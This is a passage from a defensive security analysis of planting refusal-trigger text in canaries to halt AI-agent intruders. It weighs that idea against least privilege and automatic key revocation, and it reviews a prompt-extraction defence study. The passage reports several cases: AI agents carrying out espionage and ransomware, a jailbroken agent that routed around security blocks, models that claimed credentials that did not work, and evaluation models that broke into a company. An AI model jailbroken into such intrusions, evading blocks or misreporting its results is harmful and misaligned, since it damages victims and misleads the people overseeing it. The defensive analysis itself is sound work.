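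Smith, arguing that the attacker may not be human, cites Mandiant's median of 22 seconds between a first intrusion and the hand-off to a second criminal group. Kutscher explains that the time fell from more than eight hours in 2022 because the first group now often installs the second group's malware during the initial infection. Criminals can do that without an AI agent, so the figure is not evidence about AI. Smith acknowledges in a footnote that most intrusions in 2025 came from familiar failures.

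With human attackers, the defender's bigger problem is often noticing them at all. Intruders in Mandiant's cases went undetected for a median of 14 days, or 122 days in espionage cases. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026), 34% of victims first heard about the intrusion from an outside party and 14% from the attackers themselves. A canary could considerably shorten the time to detection, with or without planted text.

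### A person directing an agent

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimates that Claude Code did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

People chose the targets and made the main decisions: when to move from reconnaissance to exploitation, whether to use stolen credentials, and which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and the operator needed five to twenty minutes.

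Stopping Claude would not necessarily have prevented 80 to 90% of the attack, because that figure describes how the group divided the work, not what the people could have done themselves. The group relied mostly on standard open-source tools, which a skilled person can run by hand, though much more slowly. Claude also sometimes claimed to have credentials that didn't work, so the operators already had to check its results.

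The group could probably have recovered from a halt quite easily. Claude kept structured notes on the services, credentials and data it had found, and Anthropic says these let operators hand work over and resume after interruptions. An operator could have given the notes to a new session, whose context wouldn't contain the planted text unless the notes included it. The group's software also split the attack into small tasks for separate sub-agents and tracked progress itself, so a refusal by one sub-agent wouldn't necessarily have stopped the others. Anthropic doesn't report that any victim had planted a refusal trigger, so nobody knows how the group would have responded to one.

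A halt also leaves the agent's earlier work in place. In the database example, Claude created a hidden user account before it downloaded the results. If it had halted right after creating the account, the operator could have used the account to get back in.

The length of the delay depends mostly on how closely the operator is watching. An operator who checks every four hours might lose nearly four hours, while one who is watching the screen might lose a minute. Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* reports that Malbear Labs, a security research group, found more than 70 session transcripts in which the operator set limits, checked progress only from time to time and sent messages as short as "Go on".

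The transcripts contained no refusals, so they can't show what a halt would have done, but they do show how the agent responded to security software. When the software blocked an exploit, the agent changed its approach without being told to, and when it blocked a tunnelling tool, the agent wrote a replacement. A refusal has an advantage over these blocks, because an agent that has halted doesn't look for another way in.

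Taking over by hand also requires skill. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes security exercises that novices found very difficult in 2025, even with a chatbot and eight hours. People with no expertise can now solve them all in under an hour if they can install Claude Code. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) quotes an FBI warning that ARTEX, an open-source attack framework, lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations.

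A novice whose agent halts may not know how to continue. But restarting the agent with a different model takes much less skill than finishing the attack by hand, so even a novice may only be delayed.

### An agent running unattended

A refusal trigger is most useful against an agent that nobody is watching, because the agent may stay halted until somebody checks on it, if anybody does. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) describes an agent designed to take up to 100,000 actions without human approval. Symantec captured its instructions with a honeypot that didn't run the attacker's tools, so this is evidence of the agent's design, not of a completed attack. The agent's tasks included installing cryptocurrency-mining software, which would keep running on a victim's machine after the agent halted.

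Agents described as autonomous often depend on a person for part of the operation. The cloud security company Sysdig called JadePuffer the first known case of ransomware run by an AI agent. The agent encrypted more than 1,300 configuration records and wrote the ransom note. But Financial Express' *All about JadePuffer and why world’s first AI-ransomware attack needed a human* reports that a person had directed the agent to the target, set up the servers and supplied database credentials from an earlier compromise. If the agent had stopped, that person would still have had the credentials.

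The July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face had no human attacker. Das and Aryan report in *OpenAI's rogue AI agent signals new phase in cybersecurity risks* that OpenAI said its own models broke in during an internal test, with their cyber refusals reduced for the evaluation. Planted text about biology might still have stopped them by triggering a refusal. Nobody at OpenAI wanted the attack to succeed, so nobody there had a reason to continue it if an agent halted.

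### Controls that work on any reader

Some controls apply whether the attacker is a person or an AI model. One is least privilege, which means giving each identity only the permissions its job requires. In Tracebit's imitation account, removing the right to edit one permissions policy would close a path to administrator access for a person, a commercial agent and a modified model alike. Mandiant also recommends making administrator rights temporary, so that a stolen account has them only some of the time.

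Credentials can also be useless to whoever finds them, as with a decoy key that has no permissions or a real key that has expired. Leaving an easily guessed password active has the opposite effect. In the telecom attack, the agent reported reaching millions of patient records through a database that still used its default credentials, though Malbear doesn't say whether it checked this claim with the victim.

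Network isolation limits what an intruder can connect to. Mandiant recommends putting the systems that manage virtual machines on their own firewalled network segment. It also recommends separating backups from the company's main login system, so that one stolen account can't give access to both. A firewall can reject a connection whether a person or an AI agent requested it.

These controls can fail too. Kutscher reports that attackers now exploit vulnerabilities an estimated average of seven days before a patch exists. But the defender can repair these controls, which they can't do with the attacker's model.

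### Fourteen minutes, with and without automatic revocation

A defender can also have software cancel an intruder's keys as soon as the intruder reads a canary. The canary study described earlier gives an idea of how much this could help. The strongest models took a critical action within 14 minutes on average, and the defender's median head start was about eight minutes, according to Brucato (2026), in *Webinar*.

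Subtracting eight from 14 puts the alert at about minute six. This estimate is rough because one figure is an average and the other a median, and Smith gives a median of less than two minutes for the first contact with a canary. Hajdari makes the same subtraction but concludes that the defender has six minutes to respond. The defender actually has about eight, because the six minutes are roughly the time before the alert.

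If L is the time from the alert to the cancellation of the keys, the defender wins the race when

L < 14 − 6 = 8 minutes

The median is eight minutes, so even a team that always took exactly eight minutes would be late about half the time. Suppose a security team needs 17 minutes (five to notice the alert, ten to investigate and two to cancel the keys) and software needs one minute.

| Minute | A person cancels the keys | Software cancels the keys |
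|---|---|---|
| 0 | Agent starts with stolen keys | Agent starts with stolen keys |
| 6 | Agent reads the canary | Agent reads the canary |
| 7 | Agent keeps working | Keys stop working |
| 14 | Agent takes a critical action | Agent has no working keys |
| 23 | Keys stop working, nine minutes late | No change |

Suppose the canary also contains planted text, the agent halts at minute six, and its operator restarts it from the same point D minutes later. The critical action moves to minute 14 + D, so the person who cancels the keys at minute 23 is in time only if D is more than nine. An operator who restarts the agent after two minutes still succeeds, but one who comes back after an hour finds that the keys no longer work.

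When revocation is automatic, the halt only has to last for the minute between the alert and the revocation. Planted text therefore helps most when defenders respond slowly, although they would gain more by automating their response.

Defenders may already have less than eight minutes. In Tracebit's October experiment on deceptive traps, agents reached an objective within five minutes in 41 of 71 runs in the account with ordinary canaries. The objectives differed from the earlier study's critical actions, and Tracebit calls the five-minute figures exploratory. With all nine traps in place, agents reached an objective within five minutes in none of 70 runs, but had done so in 13 by the end. In those 13 runs, a defender could have used the delay from the traps to cancel the keys.

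Automatic revocation has limits too. By the time an agent reads the canary, it may have created new keys or taken on other roles, so the software has to cancel everything the agent obtained with the original keys. Revocation can also interrupt legitimate work. An intruder with a production service's keys could read the canary on purpose to take the service offline, so the owner needs to decide in advance which identities the software may disable.

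Exempting approved AI agents from revocation would be risky. Smith describes a feature that tags alerts to show whether the company has approved the agent involved, with Claude Code as one of the first two options. The espionage group also used Claude Code, so the name of the tool doesn't show who is directing it.

Revoking leaked credentials late still limits the damage. Help Net Security reports that a botnet used leaked credentials to make millions of calls to language models in about 24 hours, until somebody revoked them. In some similar incidents, the victim's bill passed $100,000 in a day, or more than $4,000 an hour.

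### The April 2026 study of nine configurations

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, compared asking a model to protect something with using other software to protect it. They put three secrets in a chatbot's standing instructions and had a second AI system try to extract them. It sent ten prompts per round, learned from the replies and continued for up to 500 rounds.

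The researchers ran more than 20,000 attacks against nine configurations, including one with no defence. They scored each reply from 0 to 1, with 0.3 for each secret revealed. A score of 0.9 or more counted as a critical leak.

| Defence | Round of the first critical leak |
|---|---|
| Screening of the user's input | 39 |
| Written rules against revealing secrets | 49 |
| Markers around the user's input | 84 |
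| Instructions ranked by priority | 247 |
| Rules at the start and end of the prompt | 277 |
| Output filter | None in 500 rounds |
| All defences combined | None in 500 rounds |

The output filter is ordinary application code that blocks any reply containing text from the standing instructions. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks on the two configurations that included it. They also describe six runs of 5,000 attacks each, a total of 30,000, so the 15,000 may be the count for each configuration.

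They conclude that every defence relying on the model to protect itself eventually broke. This is clearly true of the individual defences, but the combination failed less badly. When they removed the output filter and kept everything else, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the highest score was 0.1. A single secret would have scored 0.3, so the attacker obtained none of the three secrets in a form the scoring could detect.

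The scoring method also partly explains the filter's perfect record. Both the filter and the scoring checked for exact text, so a reply that encoded a secret or spelled it out letter by letter could have passed the filter and been counted as no leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They tested only single messages and compared the defences only on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off. Most of them work for Swept AI, which sells the kind of testing the paper recommends.

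Moving a defence outside the model isn't enough by itself. The input screening combined a language model with fixed rules in ordinary code, and it was the first defence to fail. Deep and colleagues explain that an attacker can word a request in endless ways, while the output filter only has to check for a known set of text. A permission check has a similar advantage, because persuasive wording can't change its result.

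The study's leak rates don't apply to refusal triggers, because its defender controlled the chatbot, its instructions and the filter. A network owner can't control an attacker's agent in this way. The closest equivalent to the output filter would be software at the edge of the network that stops known secrets from leaving, and an intruder could get past a simple version by encoding the secrets.

The study's warning about short tests does apply here. After 25 rounds, the rules at the start and end of the prompt had leaked in only 0.4% of attacks, with a worst score of 0.05, but they failed 252 rounds later. The low success rates in Tracebit's July experiment could also rise under sustained attack.

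### Counting a refusal trigger in a risk assessment

A company assessing its risk should count a refusal trigger as a possible delay, and never as a reason to loosen another control. It should assume that the planted text does nothing when estimating whether an attacker could succeed. Its estimate of how long it would have to respond can note that the text may add minutes or hours, or no time at all.

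In an invented example, a company faces 100 attacks: 60 by hand, 25 by agents that people direct, and 15 by unattended agents. The planted text permanently stops 90% of the unattended agents but only delays the directed ones. A tighter permission stops half of each kind of attack.

| Controls in place | Attacks that eventually succeed |
|---|---|
| Neither | 100 |
| Planted text only | 86.5 |
| Tighter permission only | 50 |
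| Both | 43.25 |

If the company loosened the permission because the text had stopped 90% of agents in a test, successful attacks would double, from about 43 to about 87.

This rule is strict because the company has no reliable figure for how many of its attackers use unattended agents, and a provider can change its filter without telling anyone outside. A loosened permission is also immediately available to every attacker who gets that far. If the company knew the numbers in the example, it could reasonably count the 13.5 attacks that the text stops. Companies give partial credit to other imperfect controls, and ignoring a real benefit could lead them to overspend elsewhere.

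To check its reasoning, the company can ask whether it would still accept each permission without the planted text. It should also time its response in a drill that uses an ordinary canary. If the team can cancel the keys in time without the text, any halt the text causes gives it extra room for error.
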